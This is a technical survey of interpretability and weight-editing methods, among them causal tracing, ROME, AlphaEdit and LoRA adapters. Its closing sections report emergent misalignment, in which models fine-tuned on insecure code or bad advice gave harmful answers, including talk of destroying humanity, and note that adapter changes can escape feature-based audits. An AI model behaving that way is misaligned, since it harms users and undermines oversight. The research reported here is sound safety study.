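The older logit lens omits J(l) and applies the unembedding directly to a middle layer. It agrees with the J-lens in the last few layers, but the J-lens gives sensible words earlier in the model, although its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third. A third method, the tuned lens, trains a matrix to predict the model's final output from each layer. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to give the final answer and miss the intermediate steps.

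In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones, though neither word appeared in the text. In another experiment, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer", and swapping the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" made the model answer "Rugby".

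Because the lens measures effects on output, its directions necessarily have some connection with the model's output. A fairer test split the model's full representation of a concept into a part made of 16 J-lens directions and a remainder, then changed each by the same amount. The J-lens part held only 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping it put the new word among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. The lens therefore finds directions that matter for the model's answers but misses most of what the activations contain. *J-Space*, an independent explanation on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

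Averaging over contexts makes the lens general, but it can hide a direction's effects. If a direction promotes a word in half of all contexts and suppresses it equally in the other half, its average effect on that word is zero. The lens is also limited to concepts that are single tokens. It can suggest what a model is computing at a given point, but it doesn't show which earlier parts produced the concept, which attribution graphs are meant to show.

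### Credit for training examples

Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate how an answer would change if one training example had counted slightly more. Let θ be the model's weights, L(z) its loss on training example z, and f the log-probability of the answer. Increasing how much z counts by a small amount ε changes f by about −ε ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z). Here −∇L(z) is the direction in the weights that reduces the loss on z fastest, and ∇f(θ) measures how f changes with the weights. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, accounts for how quickly the loss over all the examples rises as the weights move. H has a row and a column for every weight, so it is too big to compute for a large model. Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC for models with up to 52 billion weights. It treats each weight matrix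 separately and builds its part of H from two much smaller matrices, one for the matrix's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, this reduces about 280 trillion entries to 34 million, plus a correction to the scale of each direction.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and 2.5 billion tokens of their training data. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer and differed from question to question. For simple mathematical problems, they usually didn't contain the answer, and the same documents tended to be influential for many problems of one type, often because they demonstrated the method. This is evidence that the models hadn't merely memorised the solutions. But the formula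 describes a slight change near the finished weights, so it may not predict the effect of removing those documents and retraining the model.

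## Does locating a fact in a model show where to edit it?

An attribution method that finds which parts of a model produce an answer might also show where to edit the model to change that answer. Researchers have mostly tested this idea on single facts, such as the location of the Space Needle. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) traced where a model recalls such facts, then replaced them with rank-one changes to a single weight matrix, a method they called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Later work cast doubt on ROME's results and on whether they showed where the facts were stored, though at first they had looked like strong evidence of this.

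### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
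3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one saved activation and let the model continue from there.

The more the third run raises the probability of "Seattle" compared with the second, the more that activation matters.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, could complete correctly. The probability of the right answer averaged 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted one. Restoring the layer 15 residual vector at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 percentage points, almost half of the loss. Restoring the MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6. Restoring any single MLP's output had almost no effect, so the model seems to assemble the fact over several layers.

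The team also restored an early residual vector while holding the later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. The early vector then lost its effect, which suggests that it matters mainly because the MLPs use it. The team concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject at its last token, and that attention later carries those facts to the end of the prompt. There were exceptions, such as "Windows Media Player", where the decisive token was the first one, "Windows".

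### An MLP layer as a memory

The second matrix of an MLP, W, multiplies the list of neuron outputs, k, and adds the result to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory in which k is a key, such as the pattern of neuron outputs for "Space Needle", and Wk is the value stored under it. (These are not the keys and values of attention heads.) A matrix can easily work this way. If the keys are perpendicular and have length 1, the matrix

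v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ + …

turns k₁ into v₁, k₂ into v₂ and so on. With more keys than dimensions, the keys overlap and the matrix can usually return the values only approximately.

To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME first needs a key and a value. The key k* is the average of the neuron outputs at the subject's last token, taken over 50 short random texts that end with the subject. To get the value v*, ROME keeps the weights fixed and uses gradient descent to search for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when the vector replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower.

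### Deriving the rank-one edit

Many matrices turn k* into v*, and ROME chooses the one that best preserves the other memories. Let the columns of K be the existing keys and those of V their values. The derivation assumes that W already minimises the squared error ‖WK − V‖², which implies

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The new matrix W′ has to minimise the same error subject to W′k* = v*. The method of Lagrange multipliers handles such a condition by adding a term with an unknown vector Λ:

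W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing C for KKᵀ gives (W′ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ, and therefore

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Multiplying both sides by k* and setting W′k* to v* gives Λ = (v* − Wk*)/(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*). The complete edit is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

This update adds a single outer product, so it has rank one. C is the second-moment matrix of the layer's inputs, which records how large the neuron outputs usually are and which of them occur together. The team estimated C from Wikipedia text. It can be a sum or an average because its overall scale cancels out.

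For a small example, let W have rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that it leaves every input as it is. Let k* = (1, 1) and v* = (3, 1), and let C have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which means that ordinary inputs are typically twice as large along the first direction as along the second. Then:

- v* − Wk* = (2, 0)
- C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1)
- k*ᵀC⁻¹k* = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25

The edit adds a matrix with rows (0.4, 1.6) and (0, 0), so W′ has rows (1.4, 1.6) and (0, 1). W′ turns (1, 1) into (3, 1), as required. It also turns (1, 0) into (1.4, 0) and (0, 1) into (1.6, 1), so the edit disturbs the common direction by 0.4 and the rare one by 1.6. Without C, the edit would disturb both by 1, and the average squared disturbance on ordinary inputs would be 4 × 1² + 1 × 1² = 5, compared with 4 × 0.4² + 1 × 1.6² = 3.2 for ROME.

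In GPT-2 XL, W has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns. A rank-one edit can change all 10.24 million entries, but 8,000 numbers are enough to specify it. According to *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), an investigator can use the update's rank-one form to identify the edited layer, and the edited matrix to identify the kind of fact that changed.

### ROME's first results

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements to insert. The table shows how often the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, both on the edited prompt and on rewordings of it. The last column shows how often the correct answer remained more probable for similar subjects that the edit should not affect. Like ROME, the fine-tuning changed only one layer.

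| Model and method | Edited prompt | Rewordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Fine-tuning inserted the facts but also changed the answers for similar subjects, while ROME mostly left those answers unchanged. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to make the physicist Pierre Curie a medical researcher, the model called him a physician in several contexts but still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy. Fifteen volunteers judged text from models edited with ROME to be more consistent with the inserted facts, but somewhat less fluent, than text from models edited with a more constrained kind of fine-tuning.

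The team also tried ROME at different layers and tokens. On average, edits worked best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where causal tracing had found the strongest effects. They took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts. The same group soon extended ROME with MEMIT, which spreads edits over several layers and can insert many facts at once. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to a model that isn't a transformer.

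### Tracing and editing, fact by fact

Two averages can agree even if tracing a particular fact says nothing about where to edit that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion weights, completed correctly. They traced each fact through the MLP layers, then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers in separate trials. They scored an edit by

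(p′ − p)/(1 − p)

where p is the probability of the new answer before the edit and p′ the probability after it. Raising it from 0.02 to 0.51, for example, scores 0.5.

For many facts, tracing pointed to layers, such as 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), whereas it should be positive if the location of a fact mattered. The correlation was close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

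These figures need some care because ROME almost always succeeded, with an average score of 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer tested except the last. There was therefore little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% presumably comes from failures in the last layer. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of a relationship with other measures of success, with GPT-2 XL and with a second set of facts. They also tried MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and goals such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, so there was much more left for tracing to explain, yet it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the task was to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject, a task that closely resembles causal tracing.

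Their explanation is that an edit can override a fact stored elsewhere. Suppose five layers each add 2 to the logit for "Seattle". An edit to another layer can still make the model answer "Paris" if it adds 15 to the logit for "Paris". As they put it, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Causal tracing shows where information about a fact is present during the computation, but the best place to intervene may be somewhere else.

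Hase and colleagues reject tracing only as a way to choose which layer to edit. They still credit it with revealing the role of the subject's last token, which is also the best token for ROME to target on average. Some researchers now choose a layer without tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements, applies ROME at the default layer of a software toolkit. But *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of practical uses of interpretability, still presents locating a component as the step before changing it.

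### Locating the lookup instead of the output

A method that measures only effects on the final answer may find the wrong parts to edit. Suppose early MLPs look up an athlete's sport and later parts turn it into the next word. Editing the later parts can change the answer to one kind of question but leave the original sport available to other parts of the model. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues therefore tried to find the lookup itself in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

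The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read which sport an athlete plays from the activations at each layer. They chose the MLPs in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly, since the model was probably adding the information there. The CounterFact dataset has too many possible answers for probes, so they used path patching, which is activation patching along a single route between two parts of the model. They first identified the parts that directly affect the answer, then the MLPs that affect it most through those parts.

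Each set of parts was edited by fine-tuning, which rewarded the new answers, correct answers about other facts, and good predictions on general text. Most of the competing sets, including those chosen by causal tracing and at random, had the same number of weights.

One task was to assign a wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes. The training did not include multiple-choice questions, and on these, edits to the lookup layers produced the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often than the other edits. The lookup edits also did best on multiple-choice versions of CounterFact and disturbed similar facts slightly less.

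To try to recover the original facts, the team then retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. Knowing one athlete's sport doesn't help predict another's, so any recovery on the second half suggests that the information was still in the model. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of this information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

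This study agrees with Hase and colleagues that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit. Editing the parts that causal tracing identified often worked no better than fine-tuning the whole model. But location can matter when edits are tested on more than producing a new answer to the same kind of prompt. It did not always help. When the task was to change every player of one sport to golf, most choices of location did about equally well, and none of the edits to CounterFact facts was easy to reverse. The team also had to find the lookup layers partly by hand, and fine-tuning several MLPs is a much larger change than ROME's single outer product.

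### Implied facts

Using ROME to change the Space Needle's location to Paris doesn't also change what the model outputs about Seattle's landmarks, though a person who learned of the move would conclude that Seattle had lost one. Meng and colleagues report that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

The formula shows why. For any other key k, the edit changes the layer's output by

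(v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k)/(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

In the small example, the input (4, −1) makes the fraction zero, so W′ gives the same output for it as W. This preserves unrelated facts, but also facts that ought to change because they follow from the new one. A prompt about Seattle produces a different key from a prompt about the Space Needle, and the formula does not depend on whether the two are logically connected.

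An edit is more likely to carry over to implications about the same subject, because it changes what the model recalls whenever that subject appears. But the search for v* only requires the right answer to one prompt, so other details the model generates about the subject may be false. After the edit to Pierre Curie's profession, the model generated the claim that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) still finds that editing methods do much worse on related knowledge than on the edited statements themselves, particularly when the answer requires reasoning.

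### When the model has to write its own answer

Early editing tests were also easier than ordinary use. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets. For each question a model got wrong, they edited a fresh copy of the model to correct the error. On Llama-2-7b-chat, six editing methods corrected an average of 38.5% of the errors, compared with an average score of about 96% on the usual tests.

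Much of the gap comes from teacher forcing, in which the tester gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer before it predicts each new one. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model begins with "Albert", the tester replaces this with "Wilhelm" and lets the model continue, so one mistake can't lead to others. The usual tests also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, so an edited model that writes the full name twice still gets full marks.

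Yang and colleagues changed these conditions one at a time, using Llama-3-8b on 3,000 questions. Each row of the table differs from the row above by one change. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning.

| Test conditions | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, cut to length, credit for matching tokens | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 100.0% | 96.7% | 92.9% |
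| Another language model judges the whole answer | 100.0% | 95.4% | 88.6% |
| Model decides when to stop | 20.2% | 47.8% | 46.1% |
| Prompt includes task instructions | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Letting the model generate text until it stops on its own makes by far the biggest difference here. After a ROME edit, the model usually began with the new answer but often went on to repeat itself or add something irrelevant or false. This may be partly because models without chat training tend to keep writing, since instructions partly fixed it. Users of the edited model still get a bad answer, but the fall from 95.4% to 47.8% doesn't mean that half of the edits failed to change the fact.

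Results also varied widely between methods around the 38.5% average. On Llama-2-7b-chat, FT-M corrected 61.1% of the errors and ROME 58.5%, while GRACE, which stores new facts in a separate module, corrected 1.2%. On Llama-3-8b, ROME corrected 69.1% and FT-M 56.0%. ROME is therefore competitive with ordinary fine-tuning when there is only one fact to correct.

### Damage from many edits

In practice, corrections accumulate, and each edit can disturb earlier ones. In the small example, suppose a second edit should turn the key (0, 1) into (1.6, 2) instead of (1.6, 1). ROME's formula changes the second row of W′ from (0, 1) to (0, 2). The first key, (1, 1), now gives (3, 2) instead of (3, 1), because C describes ordinary text and does not include the key from the first edit.

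When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row, none of the three models answered more than 0.2% of the edited questions correctly after editing with ROME or MEMIT, and all lost nearly all their ability to answer unrelated questions. Models edited with FT-M answered 40.5% of the edited questions correctly on average, but the edits also severely damaged their unrelated knowledge. GRACE left unrelated answers intact because it doesn't change the original weights, but it fixed only about 2% of the errors.

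MEMIT did best when it inserted all 1,000 facts in a single batch, but no method tested in batches reached 30% on Llama-3-8b. In a smaller test with five batches of 20 facts, MEMIT did well on the first batch, but its performance on those facts declined as it added others. Later batches worked less well even when first added.

### Editing in unused directions

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to prevent this damage by restricting edits to directions that ordinary inputs hardly use. The team collects the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix K₀. If a weight change Δ satisfies ΔK₀ = 0, the layer's output for those keys does not change. Such changes lie in what the team calls the null space of K₀.

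To find the unused directions, they compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ and keep those with eigenvalues of at most 0.01. If these eigenvectors are the columns of a matrix Û, then P = ÛÛᵀ removes everything from a vector except its component along the unused directions. For a single fact, and without a term that keeps the change small, the edit is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(Pk*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀPk*)

Inputs regularly use both directions in the earlier example, so no such edit is possible. Suppose instead that inputs almost never use the second direction, and the lower diagonal entry of C is 0.001 instead of 1. P then keeps only the second direction, so Pk* = (0, 1) and W′ has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). W′ turns (1, 1) into (3, 1) and leaves the output for the common input (1, 0) unchanged. ROME would have changed that output by only 0.0005, but small changes can add up over thousands of edits. AlphaEdit also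 adds a term to protect the keys of earlier edits.

Even in theory, AlphaEdit couldn't edit a fact whose subject had the key (1, 0), because Pk* would be zero. Its guarantee also covers only the sampled keys, and only approximately, because eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in practice and the cut-off treats small ones as zero.

Fang and colleagues compared AlphaEdit with MEMIT by making 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B. AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on the edited facts and 94.2% on rewordings, while MEMIT scored 65.7% and 64.7%. The score for similar subjects fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT. AlphaEdit therefore does less damage than MEMIT, but its guarantee covers only sampled facts, so an edit can still affect similar subjects. Its advantage also depends on the model, since MEMIT scored 98.6% on the edited facts in GPT-J.

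CounterFact scores, as Meng and colleagues defined them, compare the probabilities of two answers, so these results don't show whether the edited model gives a good answer and then stops. Yang and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit. Researchers were still working on these questions in 2026. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) concerns the theoretical limits of such methods, while the title *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) suggests that long series of edits need not end in collapse. The title *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) indicates that researchers also question how side effects are measured. Meng and colleagues had already warned that tests on randomly chosen unrelated facts miss much of the damage, because an edit is most likely to affect similar subjects.

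### What a successful edit proves

A successful ROME edit shows that changing one matrix is enough to change the model's answer. It also shows that the neuron outputs at the subject's last token distinguish that subject from others well enough to serve as a key. Neither result shows that the matrix held the original fact. ROME searches for a value that produces the new answer, so it can succeed by overriding information from other layers.

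An edited model can give a new answer while still encoding the old fact. Guo and colleagues edited models to assign athletes a new sport, then applied their probes. After edits guided by causal tracing, the probes could still read the original sport from some early layers with almost perfect accuracy, even though the models answered with the new one. After edits to the lookup layers, the probes found the new sport earlier and more consistently.

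An edit supports a claim about where a fact is stored only if it works better than an equally large edit elsewhere, both on questions in new formats and after attempts to restore the original fact. Edits to the lookup layers pass this test for facts about individual athletes, which is good evidence that these layers have a special role in recalling those facts. But the lookup layers are a group of MLPs, so the result does not locate a fact in a single matrix.

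An edit is better evidence about the existing weights when researchers don't optimise it to produce the desired answer, as in Vigouroux and Sharkey's swap of "np" and "pd".

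## What can low-rank adapters correct, and what else do they change?

ROME and its successors calculate a weight change from a formula, and each change alters one fact. Many faults are broader than a single fact. A habit of flattering users, for example, affects answers on every subject, and nobody can specify a single key and value that would remove it. Developers usually correct such habits by training the model on examples of better behaviour, often with a LoRA adapter. The adapter restricts the change in each weight matrix to a low rank, but training determines the directions of that change.

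### Why a few directions can be enough

A trained model already represents a great deal, so training may only need to connect existing representations to change its behaviour. Suppose that the residual vector extends along a direction v when the user states an opinion, and that adding a vector u makes the model less likely to agree. Adding the rank-one matrix uvᵀ to the weights then makes the model less likely to agree in just those cases.

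Hu and colleagues based LoRA on the hypothesis that good low-rank solutions exist. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) traces this hypothesis to a 2021 result by Aghajanyan and colleagues, who found that training a small number of parameters is enough to reach 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. Even if good low-rank solutions exist, full fine-tuning may find different ones.

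Another argument compares how much information training provides with how much an adapter can store. *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, applies it to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the successful attempts. Each attempt provides roughly one bit of information, namely whether the answer was right, so 32 attempts at each of 10,000 maths problems provide about 320,000 bits. A rank-one adapter for all the matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million weights, and earlier research found that networks can store around 2 bits per weight. Even at the lowest possible rank, the adapter can therefore store almost 20 times as much information as this training provides.

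Ordinary training on text provides far more information, up to about one bit per token. Memorising 100 million tokens could take 100 million bits, but the rank-one adapter can hold only 6 million. Learning general patterns from the text probably takes less, but nobody knows how much less.

### When adapters match full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines tested these predictions on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. The team searched for the best learning rate (the size of the training steps) separately for each condition. The best rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so a comparison that uses one rate for both is unfair to one of them.

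On small and medium-sized sets of instructions and reasoning examples, high-rank adapters learned as fast as full fine-tuning and reached the same loss. Lower-rank adapters kept up at first, then fell behind. The higher the rank, the later this happened, as one would expect if the adapters were running out of capacity. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, even rank one matched full fine-tuning. LoRA also needs about two thirds as much computation per training pass as full fine-tuning.

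The report describes three situations in which LoRA does worse:

- The training data exceed the adapter's capacity. Learning then slows down, though it doesn't stop at a fixed limit.
- Training processes many examples per step. A higher rank does not close this gap, which probably comes from training a product of two matrices instead of a single matrix.
- The adapter covers only the attention matrices. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-256 adapter for attention did worse than a rank-128 adapter for the MLPs, although both had about 250 million weights.

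These comparisons measure loss on the training task or reward on maths problems. Two models can score the same on both and still differ in what else the training changed.

### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues found such a difference in the weights themselves. They computed the singular vectors of each matrix before and after fine-tuning, and looked for strong new ones that they call intruder dimensions. A singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with every singular vector of the original matrix is below a chosen threshold.

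A small example shows how a low-rank change can produce a new direction. Suppose W has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its strongest direction is (1, 0). Adding a rank-one change of strength 0.2 along (1, 1)/√2 tilts the strongest direction by less than 6 degrees. A change of strength 10 tilts it by 42 degrees, close to the 45 degrees that would align it with (1, 1)/√2. In two dimensions, the new direction is always within 45 degrees of at least one original direction, but in 4,096 dimensions, a direction spread evenly over the original ones has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with each.

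In LLaMA2-7B, adapters with ranks up to 256 produced intruders among the ten strongest singular vectors. Full fine-tuning almost never did, and neither did an adapter of rank 2,048 trained on maths. Models with more intruders lost more performance on tasks or text outside the fine-tuning data, but they were no better at the new task.

The team tested whether intruders cause the forgetting by shrinking the strongest one in each matrix after training. In a rank-256 maths adapter, cutting these intruders to 30% of their strength reduced forgetting by 33.3% and test accuracy by only 0.1%. Shrinking original singular vectors of similar strength made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that part of what the adapter had learned damaged the model and wasn't needed for the task.

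After a single task, LoRA models had usually still forgotten less than fully fine-tuned ones. The team also trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on six tasks in succession, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next task. Each task added its own intruders, and here the LoRA models forgot more than the fully fine-tuned one, with the lowest ranks doing worst. If a model is corrected repeatedly this way, the side effects will probably build up.

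Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, calculate how strong an adapter can be before intruders appear. For each layer, they use the singular values of the original matrix to compute a critical strength θ. If σ is the largest singular value of BA and γ is the scaling factor applied to it, they predict an intruder once the adapter's strength is multiplied by more than

s* = θ/(γσ)

An s* below 1 means the adapter already produces an intruder at its normal strength. Full fine-tuning spreads its change over so many directions that none of them reaches the threshold.

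Across 18 adapters and 9,840 tests of individual layers, the prediction was within a factor of two of the measured threshold 82% of the time. Assigning every layer its adapter's median threshold does slightly better, at 83%, but that requires measuring the thresholds, whereas the formula needs only the weights. The formula also ranks a layer with an intruder at normal strength as riskier than one without about 89% of the time. The share of adapted layers with intruders varies widely between models. At rank 256, it was 0% in OLMo-2, 8% to 17% in Qwen and Llama, and 91% in Mistral.

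### Reading a rank-one adapter

Full fine-tuning slightly changes billions of weights, which makes the changes hard to study. A rank-one adapter is much simpler, because what it adds to a matrix's output at each token depends on a single number, v·x, where x is the matrix's input and v is the adapter's input direction. Researchers can record that number on any text to see when the adapter is active, much as they do with a neuron.

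In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) used this to study how models learn to reason at length before they answer. They trained a rank-one adapter for every attention and MLP matrix of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Together, the adapters have under 10 million weights, less than 0.03% as many as the model. The table compares the adapted model's scores on three tests of maths and science with those of full fine-tuning.

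| Test | Original model | Rank-one adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The lowest share comes from a test with only 30 problems, of which the adapter solved 15 and full fine-tuning solved 18, so the true gap could easily be smaller or larger. The high shares fit the capacity argument, since the worked solutions come to roughly 10 million tokens, or at most about 10 million bits, which an adapter of this size could just about store.

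The adapter has one direction for each of the seven matrices in each of 64 layers, so it produces 448 numbers at every token. To find out what each direction responds to, the team gave a language model the 64 passages on which that direction was most active. The adapter's directions respond more often than ordinary MLP neurons to answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and phrases that organise an argument. In examples the researchers picked for clarity, one direction responds to the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write when they start to check their work, and another responds to single-letter variables and exponents.

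The language model judged only 22% of the directions to have one clear meaning, about the same proportion as for neurons. Ward and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on the 448 numbers, which gave roughly 2,000 features, 62% of them clear. A single direction can therefore combine several functions, even in a rank-one adapter. Heap and colleagues showed that features of random networks can also receive convincing labels, so the labels alone don't establish that the adapter uses these concepts to reason.

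The ablations give better evidence of which parts matter. Removing all of the adapter's attention parts made it do worse, though it still beat the original model. Performance collapsed when the MLP parts were removed, falling below the original model's on one of the three tests. When parts were removed one at a time, the model's predictions changed most for parts in the middle and late layers, especially those at the MLPs' gate matrices, which help control how active each neuron is. The importance of the MLP parts is consistent with Thinking Machines' finding that adapters for attention alone do worse.

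Attempts to control the model through individual directions were inconclusive. A direction had a noticeable effect only when added at more than 50 times its normal strength, and the model then tended to backtrack and write "Wait". The adapter is easy to monitor, and it is clear which of its parts contribute most, but how those parts improve the model's reasoning remains unexplained, perhaps because many small contributions work together.

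### Small weight changes, wide effects

Every later layer responds to a weight change, so even the rank-4 adapter that Prasanth K tested in Gemma-2-9B shifted the residual stream in more than a few directions. Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for the original model, split the shifts at layer 38 into about 30 active features per token for the rank-4 adapter and 42 for the rank-32 adapter. The rank-32 adapter had eight times the rank but produced only 38% more active features.

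The study also tested whether existing tools could detect the change. Gemma Scope's reconstruction error was larger than the shift itself at every layer tested. Autoencoders trained on the shifts had errors 46% to 86% smaller. An auditor who relies on features from the original model could therefore miss part of what an adapter does. But Gemma Scope's autoencoders were built for whole activations, not differences between them, so some of the error may be unrelated to new features.

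The evidence that the adapters created new directions is weaker. On average, a feature from the new autoencoders had a cosine similarity of 0.071 with its closest match in Gemma Scope. The paper compares this with about 0 for random directions, but that is the expected value for a single pair. The best match among 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions would average about 0.067, so the new features match Gemma Scope's hardly better than random directions would. It is hard to know how unusual that is without comparing two autoencoders trained separately on the original model. The adapted models gave the same outputs as the original on the test prompts, so even a large shift in activations may not visibly change behaviour.

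### Misbehaviour from a tiny adapter

A small adapter can also change behaviour far more than you would expect from its training examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with code that contained undisclosed security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including misogynistic answers and talk of destroying humanity. This effect, called emergent misalignment, appeared in about 20% of GPT-4o's answers to a set of test questions.

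Turner and colleagues (2025) showed that a rank-one adapter is enough to cause emergent misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a single rank-one adapter trained on risky financial advice. Such an adapter is not necessarily weak, since theirs had a scaling factor α of 256. Turner and colleagues had also reported that the adapter's direction turned suddenly during training, which seemed to mark when misalignment emerges. Rao and colleagues saw one such turn when they first trained the model on bad advice, but none when they later realigned it and misaligned it again, so the turn is not a reliable warning of misalignment.

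In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) examined how the effect depends on rank. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code and, for each rank, sampled 800 answers to eight unrelated questions. A language model judged which answers were both coherent and misaligned. Models trained at higher ranks often replied with code, so the last column counts only coherent answers in prose.

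| Training method | Misaligned, of all answers | Misaligned, of coherent prose |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| Rank 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| Rank 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| Rank 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | at most 1.6% |

The smallest adapter did the most harm. The exact values are uncertain, since the pair's main comparison gave 3.4% for rank 32, but the trend is large. The pair suggest that a rank-one adapter has too little capacity to learn the narrow skill of writing insecure code, so training instead strengthens the model's existing general tendency to behave badly. With a higher rank, training can build a separate mechanism for the code.

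This pattern doesn't hold in general, so neither a low nor a high rank is safe in itself. Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion weights showed no peak at low ranks, and at most about 2% of their answers were misaligned at any rank. Full fine-tuning of the 32-billion-weight model on bad medical advice made about 22% of its answers misaligned, compared with 1% for good medical advice.

### Is there one direction for misalignment?

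To look for the general tendency, Drake and Eberstadt subtracted the average activation on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones. They compared the resulting direction with the overall shift in activations caused by fine-tuning on insecure code. The cosine similarity was +0.17 with a rank-1 adapter, +0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 after full fine-tuning, while random directions gave about 0. The trend fits their explanation. But a cosine similarity of 0.17 means the direction accounts for only about 3% of the shift's squared length, so even at rank 1 most of the shift was in other directions.

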